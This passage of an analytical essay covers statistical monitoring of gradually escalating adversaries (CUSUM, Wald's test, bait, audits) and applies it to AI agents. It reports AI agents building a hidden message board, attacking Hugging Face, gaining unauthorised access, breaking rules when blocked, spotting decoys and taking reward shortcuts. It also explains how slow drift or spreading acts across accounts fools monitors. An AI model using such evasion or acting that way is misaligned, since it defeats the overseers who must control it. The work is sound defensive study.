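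Now suppose she adds 2 stolen dollars to one withdrawal, 4 to the next, and keeps doubling. Ignoring the ordinary variation, the two detectors respond like this:

| Theft | Reading $x$ | Single-reading rule | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 | | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.4 | | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.8 | | 0.3 |
| 4th | 1.6 | | 1.4 |
| 5th | 3.2 | Alarm | 4.1 |
| 6th | 6.4 | Alarm | 10.0 (alarm) |

The single-reading rule catches her one theft earlier, which matters because the sixth theft is 64 dollars and the first five total only 62.

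Which rule raises an alarm first depends on how fast the thefts grow. If each theft is 50 percent larger than the last, again starting from 2 dollars, both rules raise an alarm at the eighth theft. If each is 20 percent larger, CUSUM raises an alarm at the 14th and the single-reading rule at the 16th.

A clerk who doesn't escalate at all might take an extra 10 dollars every time, a steady excess of 1 standard deviation. The single-reading rule will catch her only when she happens to steal on a day when her honest withdrawal would already have been unusually large. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

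| Steady excess (standard deviations) | Single-reading rule | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

(The figures are for versions that also look for unusually low readings.)

CUSUM takes about 10 readings to catch a steady excess of 1, compared with 44 for a simple threshold, and it produces fewer false alarms. So a simple threshold works well against an adversary who overreaches abruptly, but catching a restrained one requires memory of earlier readings. This takes little storage, since the monitor only has to keep one number per account.

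Both the textbook and Bourazas note that people often run the two detectors together. Their false alarms then add up, to as many as about one every 206 readings.

A monitor using CUSUM also has to choose what size of excess to look for. Bourazas cites a proof that setting $k$ to half that excess gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. If the clerk takes less than $k$, the total still tends to fall, so catching her depends on luck.

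CUSUM can also help with a look-back review. Bourazas estimates that a change began just after the total was last at zero. In the doubling example that would be the third theft, so an owner should start his search earlier than the estimate to avoid missing the first two.

After dealing with an alarm, a monitor can restart the total at $h/2$ instead of zero, in case the response didn't work. According to the textbook, this cuts the average time to catch a steady excess of 1 from about 10 readings to 6, while false alarms increase only slightly, from one every 465 readings to one every 430. This extra sensitivity could have helped OpenAI in July, when its agents built a new message board within two days of losing the old one.

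All these averages assume that each honest reading is independent of the one before, but clerks have busy weeks, when one large withdrawal follows another. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to produce one false alarm every 200 readings produces one every 38 if neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and monitor only the difference. This also hides part of a steady theft, because the predictions rise once the thefts begin. With a correlation of 0.5, a clerk who takes an extra 10 dollars every time adds 10 dollars to the difference the first time, but only 5 dollars each time after that.

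Researchers have started to use CUSUM on AI agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up how surprising an agent's behaviour is on several measures, so that it can raise an alarm before the agent fails at its task. But an agent can fail without doing anything forbidden, so detecting failures early wouldn't show that the method catches adversaries.

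A detector's settings may also be hard to reuse across models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on one language model and applied it unchanged to two others, to find conversations where the researchers had introduced a gradual change. It caught 6 of 18 on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A different rule caught 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations with no such change.

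### Wald's sequential test

CUSUM is a way to detect whether an account has changed. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a related method, the sequential test, for deciding between two explanations of a series of observations. The sequential test lets a monitor stop collecting evidence as soon as it is strong enough, instead of waiting for a fixed amount.

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies the method to network scanning, in which someone tries many addresses to find out which have machines that respond. Most attempts by honest visitors succeed because they usually know which address they want, while most of a scanner's guesses fail.

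The researchers assumed that 80 percent of an honest visitor's attempts succeed and 20 percent of a scanner's. A failure is then four times as likely to come from a scanner as from an honest visitor, and a success is four times as likely to come from an honest visitor. The monitor starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 4 after each failure and divides it by 4 after each success. (It counts only the first attempt at each address.)

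Let $\beta$ be the share of scanners that the monitor should catch, and $\alpha$ the share of honest visitors that it may flag by mistake. Wald showed that the monitor can get very close to both targets by flagging a visitor when the ratio reaches

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

and clearing the visitor when it falls to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\beta$ at 99 percent and $\alpha$ at 1 percent, these limits are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64 and a fourth brings it to 256, so the monitor flags the visitor after the fourth. If the visitor has one success along the way, the monitor needs six attempts to flag them.

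Jung and colleagues tried this on a day's traffic at each of two research laboratories. They compared it with the scan detectors in two existing systems, Bro and Snort, which use simple thresholds. As the laboratories used it, Bro flagged visitors who tried 20 addresses, counting only failures for some common services. Snort flagged anyone who contacted 5 addresses within 60 seconds. These are the results from the larger laboratory, in Berkeley:

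| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged (of 121) | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Suspected scanners flagged (of 692) | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Apparently honest visitors flagged (of 2,811) | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses tried before detection | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The sequential test flagged about 1 percent of the apparently honest visitors, in line with its target. Of those 30 false alarms, 29 came from web crawlers, which scan networks to index websites, and proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. At the other laboratory, the test flagged all 7 known scanners and none of the 96 honest visitors.

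But the way the researchers identified scanners affects the comparison. The known scanners were the ones Bro had already flagged, so Bro was bound to catch them all. The suspected scanners were visitors whose attempts had mostly failed, which is also what the sequential test measures. Jung and colleagues admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The comparison with Snort on known scanners is more informative. Snort missed almost half of them, probably because many were too slow for its 60-second window. The sequential test depends on the number of attempts, not their speed, so scanning slowly doesn't help a scanner avoid detection.

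The test works quickly because scanners' connection attempts fail much more often than those of honest visitors. If scanners succeeded 40 percent of the time instead of 20, the expected number of attempts before detection would rise from 5.4 to 11.8. Honest visitors can also look more like scanners when an address that worked yesterday fails today. Alsaleh and van Oorschot reconsider the method for networks where machines and services come and go in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*.

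Wald's test suits an adversary who is hostile from the first act. It works less well for a clerk who is honest for years before her first theft, because the monitor would have cleared her long before. In the version that Jung and colleagues tested, the monitor stops checking visitors once it has cleared them. CUSUM avoids this problem because it never clears anyone permanently. Bourazas explains that it is Wald's test, except that the monitor resets its score to zero whenever the accumulated evidence favours honesty.

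Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, adapted the test to use how fast a machine contacts new addresses. This is closer to detecting escalation, because a machine infected with a fast-spreading worm suddenly contacts far more addresses than before.

### Why a rise is weak evidence on its own

Honest visitors to a network rarely fail repeatedly, but employees often have a good reason to spend more or log in to more machines, such as a promotion or a new project.

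Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is hostile. Suppose also that 60 percent of hostile accounts show a sharp rise in activity, compared with 2 percent of honest ones. Among 100,000 accounts, a monitor that flags every such rise will flag 60 of the 100 hostile accounts and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 2.9 percent of the flagged accounts are hostile, even though a hostile account is 30 times as likely to show the rise as an honest one.

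Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms at a rate of 1 in 100,000, 66 percent of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70 percent of intrusions, the figure would fall to 58 percent. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection.

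When adversaries are rare, reducing false alarms does much more to make alarms trustworthy than catching a larger share of adversaries does. Axelsson also expected staff to start ignoring a system that was wrong half the time. He based this on studies of industrial plant operators and had no experiments on security staff. The worry is still plausible, since staff at Société Générale easily closed alerts about Kerviel that turned out to be real.

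CUSUM has the same problem. Even with one false alarm every 465 readings, a company with 10,000 clerks who each make one withdrawal a day would have more than 20 false alarms a day.

According to an approximation that Bourazas gives, doubling the limit $h$ from 5 to 10 would reduce the company's false alarms to about one a week. The average time to catch a steady excess of 1 would only double, from about 10 withdrawals to 20. This is because the gap between false alarms grows exponentially with $h$, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. Even so, over 250 working days the company would have about 35 false alarms and perhaps 10 real thieves. It would have more false alarms if honest clerks sometimes had to make enormous withdrawals, which are almost impossible under the bell curve.

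The other solution is to look for more evidence about the accounts that have already shown a rise. The figures here are invented, but they show how much the kind of evidence matters:

| Second sign | Share of flagged hostile accounts with it | Share of flagged honest accounts with it | Hostile share of accounts with both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another measure of the same rise | 90% | 80% | 3% |
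| Payments to a new recipient | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| A cleared security log | 20% | 0.02% | 97% |

The first sign adds almost nothing, because whatever made an honest person's spending rise will probably show up in both measures. The best evidence is behavior that is rare among honest people and unrelated to the usual innocent reasons for a rise. Bait can provide such evidence, but many adversaries won't produce it. In the last row, the monitor can be almost certain that accounts with both signs are hostile, but these include only 12 of the 100 hostile accounts.

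Investigators can also check a suspect's innocent explanation with someone else, as Société Générale finally did when it phoned Kerviel's supposed trading partner.

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond, because acting on every signal is costly when so many are false, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting makes sense if an adversary is likely to leave more evidence before doing much harm, but it works poorly against criminals who pass their access to a ransomware group within seconds of breaking in.

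### Baselines that move

NIDES, the intrusion detector described earlier, keeps updating its baselines to allow for changes in honest behaviour. Similarly, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for AI agents that learn or drift after deployment.

If a monitor keeps updating its baseline, slowly growing thefts may come to count as normal. Axelsson warned that an attacker could train such a system to treat his activities as "nothing out of the ordinary."

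To see how this works, suppose the monitor moves the clerk's baseline 5 percent of the way towards each new withdrawal, and she steals 20 cents more each time than the time before. At first her withdrawals pull away from the baseline. But the larger the gap, the faster the baseline moves, until it rises as quickly as her thefts do. If $r$ is the increase per withdrawal and $\lambda$ is the fraction by which the baseline moves, the gap settles at

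$$\frac{r}{\lambda} = \frac{0.20}{0.05} = 4 \text{ dollars}$$

That is 0.4 standard deviations, less than the 0.5 that CUSUM subtracts at each withdrawal, so the total tends to stay near zero. By her 500th withdrawal she is taking an extra 100 dollars, and the monitor treats all but 4 dollars of that as normal. If the baseline had stayed at 50 dollars, CUSUM would have caught her at around the 47th withdrawal, when she was taking about 9 dollars extra. Updating the baseline more slowly would help, but the monitor would then take longer to adjust to honest changes.

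*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this effect in a system that checks an AI agent's decisions about engine maintenance. The agent relies on predictions of how much longer each engine will last, and an attacker tries to distort those predictions so that healthy engines appear to need urgent work. The monitor compares each prediction with recent ones it has accepted.

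In tests on simulated engine data, the monitor was very effective against an attacker who had only one chance. Such an attacker could force needless maintenance at only 4.6 percent of the points tested on healthy engines. Against an attacker who made a series of small changes, each within the monitor's tolerance, the figure was 63.8 percent, and the monitor never raised an alarm in time. Each change it accepted became part of the history that it used to judge the next. A shorter history was even easier to shift. When the monitor used the last 5 predictions instead of the last 30, the figure rose to 86.8 percent. (These are upper limits, because the researchers gave this attacker more control than a real one would probably have.)

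The researchers then tried updating the reference only when someone inspected the engine. With an inspection every 25 cycles of use, the attacker's figure fell to 48.0 percent, from 63.8 percent with the constantly updated history. With an inspection every 50 cycles, it was slightly worse, at 65.5 percent. Engines wear out, so an old reference no longer describes them well, and the monitor had to accept a wider range of predictions. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a full solution needs a reference that the attacker can't influence. They also suggest treating a long run of small steps in the same direction as a warning in itself.

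The clerk's employer can use the updating baseline for daily alarms and compare it every few months with a fixed reference, such as the figure from last year's audited accounts. After 500 withdrawals, the baseline would have risen from 50 dollars to about 146. The rise might be honest, but the employer would know that it needed an explanation.

A fixed baseline is useful only if it predates the trouble. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the models' performance declined from the first turn of a conversation, so even the earliest data available for a baseline included some of the decline. OpenAI would have had a similar problem if it had built a baseline from its server's June traffic. The agents had been leaving notes on the server since May, so their message board would have looked normal.

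Group profiles like those in NIDES can help here, because a clerk who has stolen since her first day may still stand out from her colleagues. They work less well when a whole group misbehaves together, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Joining records

Even a good detector can fail if it uses data on only part of what an adversary does. Suppose a monitor uses CUSUM but resets the total to zero whenever a user logs out. With a steady excess of 1, the total rises by about 0.5 per reading. If each session contains five readings, the total reaches only about 2.5 before it resets, so it will seldom reach the limit of 5, however many sessions there are.

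*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that safeguards on AI agents typically assess each message in isolation, with no record of earlier sessions or of related agents' activity. It cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. Over many sessions and through many subordinate agents, the attackers had led it to treat the work as authorised security testing. A monitor that saw only one session might well have classified the work the same way.

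An adversary can also spread forbidden acts over several accounts. Suppose a thief takes an excess of 3 standard deviations in total, split equally among nine accounts. Each account shows an excess of only a third of a standard deviation, which is too small for CUSUM to accumulate. If the monitor adds the nine accounts together, the excess is again 3 times one account's standard deviation. The standard deviation of the total is also 3 times as large (the square root of nine), because the accounts' random variations partly cancel out. The combined excess is therefore 1 standard deviation of the total, which CUSUM catches after about 10 readings on average.

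The monitor has to identify which accounts belong together, perhaps because they pay the same recipient or log in from the same device. If it instead adds up all 900 accounts, of which the thief uses nine, the same excess is only a tenth of a standard deviation.

Searching for such connections creates its own false alarms. A company with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs of accounts. If one innocent pair in a million looks suspicious, investigators will have about 50 false leads.

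The scanning test has the same gap, because Jung and colleagues designed it to judge one address at a time. They say it would be hard to adapt to a group of addresses that each try only a couple of machines, and they suggest combining weak signals from several addresses instead. Hugging Face used an AI system to connect several signals in this way, and so caught the agents that attacked it in July.

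Wald's method shows how weak signals can add up to strong evidence. If a rogue trader is four times as likely as an honest one to trigger an alert, a single alert is weak evidence. Five such alerts, if independent, are about 1,000 times as likely with a rogue trader as with an honest one. If 1 trader in 1,000 is rogue, those five alerts would raise the chance that this trader is rogue to roughly 50 percent. Société Générale's 74 alerts about Kerviel were scattered across several departments. One odd trade can set off several alerts, so treating all 74 as independent would have overstated the evidence, but even a cautious count would have made a strong case for investigating him.

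Escalation by AI agents may not be visible in any single agent's record. In July, OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, or about 60 each, which might not look like much for an agent that runs for days. But 70,000 was a lot for a server that was only supposed to supply software, and OpenAI could have seen it by counting the server's total traffic.

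## How a monitor can make an adversary show itself sooner

Counting its server's traffic could have shown OpenAI that its agents were escalating, but only once the escalation was under way. A monitor can also change an adversary's environment so that the adversary gives itself away earlier, or so that one mistake exposes more of what it has already done. There are at least five ways to do this, and they work on different causes of escalation.

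### Staged access

A monitor can give newcomers a little access at first and add more only after a period of good behaviour. A new clerk might be allowed to approve payments of up to 100 dollars for three months, then up to 500, then up to 2,000. If she took the job to steal, she must either steal while she can take very little or work honestly until her limit rises.

Economists call this "starting small". In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), two partners don't know whether they can trust each other. They jointly set the stakes, then each chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. In their best arrangements, the stakes generally start low and grow, and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners soon behave differently. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first, presumably because they can set the first stakes so low that a betrayal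 would hardly matter. Arms treaties work similarly. According to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, countries usually disarm in phases because one huge step would be disastrous for a country that kept its word if the other cheated.

Starting small causes delay. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, model companies in rich countries that place trial orders with suppliers in poorer ones. A trial costs money and postpones the profitable large order, so it makes sense only for suppliers who look too promising to reject but too risky to trust straight away. The case for a trial gets stronger as the large order gets riskier.

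Starting small can also reduce the need for monitoring. If every buyer insists on a small trial first, a supplier who cheats and loses a customer has to go through another trial with the next one. The supplier therefore has more to lose by cheating, so buyers can keep it honest with less supervision.

But Rauch and Watson's buyer wants to know whether a supplier is competent. An incompetent supplier can't fake a well-made order, but a thief can easily be honest for three months. When she steals depends partly on how fast her access grows. The bust-out borrower described earlier, whose credit limit rose by 1,000 dollars a month, did best to wait until it reached 24,000. If the lenders raised his limit by only 3 percent a month, the 4 percent monthly risk of losing his accounts would outweigh the growth, and he would do best to steal the first 2,000 dollars immediately. An honest borrower would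 then need seven years to get from 2,000 dollars to 24,000, instead of 22 months.

Staged access works against people who planned a large theft all along and who lose something by waiting. It does little against those who start out honest. Leeson had no hidden losses when he arrived in Singapore, and someone like him would pass the early stages without pretending. An adversary who loses nothing by waiting can pass every stage.

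A developer also has to consider how many copies of an AI agent will share a permission. A permission that looks small for one agent may be large when 1,200 agents use it at once and share what they find.

### Bait

Bait is a planted file, credential or opportunity that no honest user has reason to touch. It relies on the adversary having to search, so it works better against the hospital intruder, who is still looking for the patient records, than against the clerk, who already knows where the money is. It may also catch people whose early successes have made them less careful.

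Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is hostile, and 30 percent of hostile users touch the bait. How much a touch proves then depends almost entirely on how often honest users touch it by mistake. For 100,000 users:

| Share of honest users who touch it | Hostile users who touch it | Honest users who touch it | Hostile share of those who touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 100 | 23% |
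| 1% | 30 | 999 | 3% |

In the first row, touching the bait is far better evidence of hostility than a sharp rise in activity, since at the same base rate only about 3 percent of users flagged for such a rise were hostile. But 70 of the 100 hostile users never touch the bait, and leaving it alone lowers the chance that a user is hostile only from 0.1 percent to 0.07 percent.

### Experiments on human attackers

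The best evidence on bait comes from experiments with professionals who test companies' security by attacking their networks. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot study in which a team of three attacked a working research network four times. The first time, 19 percent of the machines in their part of the network were decoys that looked old and easy to break into. The team didn't know about the decoys and aimed 83 percent of their attacks at them. When the attacks failed, they blamed their tools or their typing.

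The researchers later removed the decoys but told the team some were present. The team confidently identified real machines as decoys. The last time, the team received the decoys' user guide in advance and avoided detection, but only by going back to slower, older methods.

A larger experiment, the Tularosa Study, had a control group. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed results from 123 testers who each spent a day attacking a copy of the same network of 50 real machines. About half of them also faced 50 decoys, and about half were warned that there might be deception. Testers with no decoys and no warning reported 8.4 successful attacks on average, and those with both reported 1.9. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect.

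Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This was likely to happen by chance, because half the machines were decoys and any traffic to one caused an alert. Someone who picked five machines at random would have a 97 percent chance of picking at least one decoy. Similarly, 52 percent of the commands that named a machine's address named a decoy's, about what chance would produce. The testers evidently couldn't tell the decoys from real machines, but the decoys in this study don't seem to have attracted them as those in the pilot did.

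Among testers who faced decoys, those who had received the warning set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who hadn't, but only half as many tried to log in to a decoy (11 against 22). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception. If so, a defender who admits to using decoys may get earlier alarms and fewer serious attempts, without having to depend on secrecy.

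A real intruder might be more careful than the testers, who had one day, no defender watching them, and no penalty for making a lot of noise. More than half of the testers said their usual jobs last at least a week, and the hacking group Volt Typhoon had years.

In 2023, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a 45-month programme to exploit attackers' psychological weaknesses. According to IARPA's *ReSCIND* page, the programme has run more than 20 studies on human participants. One of its projects comes close to testing whether a defender can provoke overreach. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 61 people spend two days attacking a simulated small business. To trigger particular biases in 41 of them, the researchers planted items such as accounts that looked like administrators' but had no special privileges.

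The 20 people in the control group aimed 67.8 percent of their commands at machines on the real route to the data, compared with 49.5 percent for the 22 people in the later of the two groups with planted items. People who faced the planted items also made less progress (p = 0.0495) and set off more alerts on the machine that held most of the items (p = 0.038). Both p-values are only just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

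The most effective item was a note containing what looked like useful credentials. An attacker could try them at once, which was quick but risky, or use a slower and more reliable method. In one round, 12 of the 17 people who found the note took an interest in it, and it had the strongest link with extra alerts of the four items on that machine. Beltz and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains. They suggest that the slower method would feel like losing time, though a simpler explanation is that attackers like shortcuts.

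Not all the bait worked. A decoy file with a password was associated with fewer alerts, perhaps because people trying to open a file trigger few alerts elsewhere. The researchers also ran the control group in different months from the other two groups. Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages, so the study provides little evidence about what attackers do after a long run of success.

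Other studies of attackers' biases have had mixed results. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) found that expert testers fell for signs of a weakness that was extremely unlikely in context, and performed significantly worse as a result. But *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) found no significant effect of loss aversion on whether its 17 participants carried on, although a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

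By contrast, *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense*, from the contractor Charles River Analytics, reports that attackers whose gains were threatened protected them instead of advancing. The company gives no figures and is promoting its own work, but the result fits the earlier model, in which the burglar takes fewer risks when he has more to lose. If the result is right, a monitor who wants an adversary to show itself shouldn't begin by threatening its gains.

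### Bait for AI agents

AI agents may respond differently. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tasked a small language model with stealing records from a simulated service that had a real security hole. The model ignored every decoy and exploited the hole. It didn't need to explore because the first thing it found was enough.

Ghifiardi then closed the hole and put a fake credential in its place. Another small model made 20 attempts under each of three conditions:

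| Condition | Attempts that stole the records | Attempts in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Hole left open | 20 | 0 |
| Hole closed | 0 | 0 |
| Hole closed, with bait in its place | 0 | 19 |

Closing the hole was enough to prevent all the theft. The bait was still useful for identifying the attacker and cutting it off, because an attacker that merely fails can look for another hole. The instructions told the model where to look, so nearly every attempt was bound to find the bait. A larger model on an unfamiliar network might behave differently.

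In a further trial, an AI agent with legitimate access also took the bait. It already had the correct credential, but it visited the page with the fake one, used that instead and lost its access. One case can't establish a rate, but the earlier table shows that if even 1 percent of honest agents did this, touching the bait would be almost worthless as evidence.

The objection that bait entraps the honest is harder to answer for AI agents than for human staff. A monitor can leave bait for staff somewhere their work would never take them, and avoid inviting anyone to touch it. Bait for AI agents works best where an attacker has to look, but an honest agent that is stuck may look there too. Being blocked is often enough to make an agent break the rules, as in ScopeBench, so a monitor who puts bait next to an impossible task is partly measuring a temptation the monitor created. The fairer test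 is a task the agent can finish honestly, with bait that would only save it some effort.

A monitor can also limit the damage from false alarms by responding mildly. Ghifiardi's system suspended only the agent that used the fake credential, and only for 15 minutes. Ghifiardi recommends treating such use as a strong but inconclusive signal. A short suspension delays an honest agent only briefly, and it gives an investigator time to check what else the suspended agent has been doing.

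Bait may also teach AI systems to recognise tests. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that a model that hides its aims when it suspects oversight might dismiss a claim that nobody is watching as a trap. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attacker that identified decoy systems 97 percent of the time when its instructions included clues, and 19 percent of the time without them.

Even if an AI suspects that every opportunity is bait, it has a reason to leave the real ones alone too, as long as it can't tell them apart. And *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. But neither point justifies inferring good aims from good behaviour. Training a model on its responses to bait makes that inference even less reliable, because the model can score well by learning what bait looks like. It would be safer to keep some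 kinds of bait out of training, and to conclude only that a model that ignores them hasn't failed yet.

### Random audits of small acts

A clerk who gets away with ten small thefts learns about her risk of being caught only because she doesn't know how often anyone checks. Suppose the owner announces that he will check a random 5 percent of withdrawals and lets the staff see him do it. The clerk then has a firm estimate of the risk from the start, so a run of undetected thefts should barely change it. If the owner also keeps his findings to himself until the end of the year, she can't infer from his silence in March that he missed her thefts.

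Random audits catch small thefts as well as discouraging larger ones. If an owner checks a random 5 percent of withdrawals, a clerk who steals 50 times has a 92 percent chance of having at least one theft checked. If the owner instead picks 5 percent of his clerks each year and checks all their withdrawals, he does the same amount of checking, but that clerk has only a 5 percent chance of being picked. Spreading the checks across all clerks is much better against frequent thieves, provided that a single theft looks wrong on its own. If a theft looks wrong only alongside others, the owner needs to read whole accounts.

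The main cost is labour. At a company with 10,000 clerks who each make one withdrawal a day, checking 5 percent of withdrawals means 500 checks a day. At 15 minutes each, that is full-time work for about 16 people, and nearly all the withdrawals they check will be honest.

Audits have to be unpredictable, or an adversary can prepare for them, as Kerviel did by cancelling false entries before each month-end check. A check on one random day a month would have had about an even chance of catching an entry that stood for half the month.

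It is less certain that audits deter anyone. Among the young offenders in the Pathways study, a perceived risk below 30 percent had no detectable effect on offending, and few companies could afford to check anywhere near 30 percent of their transactions. More encouragingly, a prompt to think about risks prevented cheating in Welsh's experiment. An audit can still catch people it doesn't deter, including those who have grown used to stealing.

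If audits do keep adversaries cautious, there will be less overreach for other methods to detect. The owner should accept that trade, because a clerk who never feels safe may keep stealing only 50 dollars at a time. That costs the owner far less than one theft of 5,000 dollars, and each theft gives him another chance to catch her.

Audits can also work on AI systems during training, where their effect doesn't depend on what the model believes about risk. If auditors caught half of the successful shortcuts in the earlier example of very hard tasks and cancelled the rewards, the share of rewards going to shortcuts would fall from 17 percent to 9 percent. But on tasks that the model can never solve honestly, every remaining reward would still go to a shortcut that the auditors had missed. Checking whether tasks are solvable might therefore do more good than auditing the answers.

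### Look-back reviews

Suppose a clerk has stolen 50 times in a year, and an auditor has a 2 percent chance of spotting each theft. On average, he will find one. But if spotting one theft makes him review everything else she has done, and he can then recognise the rest, he will find about 32 on average, because he has a 64 percent chance of spotting at least one and therefore finding all 50. This look-back review doesn't improve his chance of spotting a first theft, but it lets that discovery expose the others, whatever caused the clerk to escalate.

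The monitor can also change what the adversary stands to lose. If she must repay everything when caught, instead of paying a fixed penalty, then like the burglar she has more reason to stop as her takings grow.

The same threat could make a trader like Leeson more reckless. In the earlier example, another bet made sense for him if his chance of rescue was above 20 percent. Suppose the prospect of a thorough review makes exposure today two and a quarter times as bad for him, while the additional harm from being exposed later with a larger loss stays the same. The threshold then falls to 10 percent. An employer can counter this by treating people who confess early much more leniently than those it catches.

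One company's disclosure can prompt another to review its own systems. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had found three cases, all missed at the time, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

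Anthropic's first review missed an incident, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million, or roughly 2 percent, that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

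These cases show what a review can recover, but they aren't clear examples of an adversary's hidden history. An evaluation partner had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company also relied on Claude to judge the records of other Claude models, so the review may have overlooked something.

Investigators can only review records that someone has kept. Anthropic could go back to January because it still had the transcripts, but an organisation that keeps its logs for only 90 days could not have. Keeping everything costs money and means storing detailed records of many honest people's behaviour in case someone turns out to be a thief. One compromise is to keep the records for years but let investigators open them only after an alarm.

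### Delayed response

Sometimes a monitor that has spotted an adversary shows no reaction. The owner who notices the first 50 dollars missing might let the clerk carry on while he finds out whether she has an accomplice. She takes his lack of response as evidence that nobody is checking. The tactic also works on a clerk who stole the 50 dollars only to see whether anyone would react.

Whether it is worth doing depends on what he could lose in the meantime. Let $v$ be the value of what he expects to learn, $c$ the loss per day while he watches, $t$ the number of days, $e$ the chance that she does something much worse before he can stop her, and $H$ the harm if she does. He should watch only if

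$$v > ct + eH$$

Suppose a monitor watches an adversary take 50 dollars a day for ten days, with a 1 percent chance that the adversary empties an account holding 300,000 dollars in that time. Waiting costs 3,500 dollars on average, of which 3,000 comes from the risk to the account. If the monitor first moves all but 1,000 dollars out of reach, the average cost falls to 510 dollars. The main task in a delayed response is therefore to cap the possible loss before the waiting starts.

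*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a way to make website attackers reveal themselves sooner. Once the system identifies a visitor as an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests, including successful attacks, to an isolated copy of the site. The defender can then watch what the attacker does next without exposing the real site. A customer misidentified as an attacker would also be sent to the copy. An attacker identified too late can damage the real site, so the researchers record how close the system came to letting an attack through, as well as whether one succeeded.

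Even with a cap, delay is hard to defend unless the adversary's acts can be reversed. An employer can replace stolen money, but nobody can make a patient's published medical records private again. The cap also has to cover people outside the organisation, who haven't agreed to take part in the experiment. OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in.

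Someone must also have the authority and the duty to stop the adversary. Otherwise a delayed response is hard to distinguish from neglect, such as Société Générale's failure to follow up on its alerts about Kerviel.

When a monitor can't cap the loss, waiting for an adversary to overreach means accepting harm that the monitor could have prevented by acting on the first signal. Barings would probably have survived if the bank had acted a month earlier, and criminals who pass on their access to a network within seconds leave no time to watch and learn.

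First signals are often wrong. Nearly all the accounts that a company flags for a sharp rise in activity may belong to honest staff, as in the earlier example, so suspending them all would also do a lot of harm. The company can instead require a second approval for large payments from the flagged accounts while investigators look for better evidence. This barely affects honest staff and stops a thief from taking 5,000 dollars in the meantime.

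A monitor that decides to wait should set a limit in advance, such as ten days or 1,000 dollars, and stop waiting when it reaches either, because each quiet day will make waiting seem safe. The owner can misread a run of quiet days as easily as the clerk can.

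## Can a careful adversary avoid overreaching?

Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed in some networks for at least five years, partly by doing very little, so an adversary can hold back. Estimating how many do so is much harder, because careful adversaries are less likely to be recorded.

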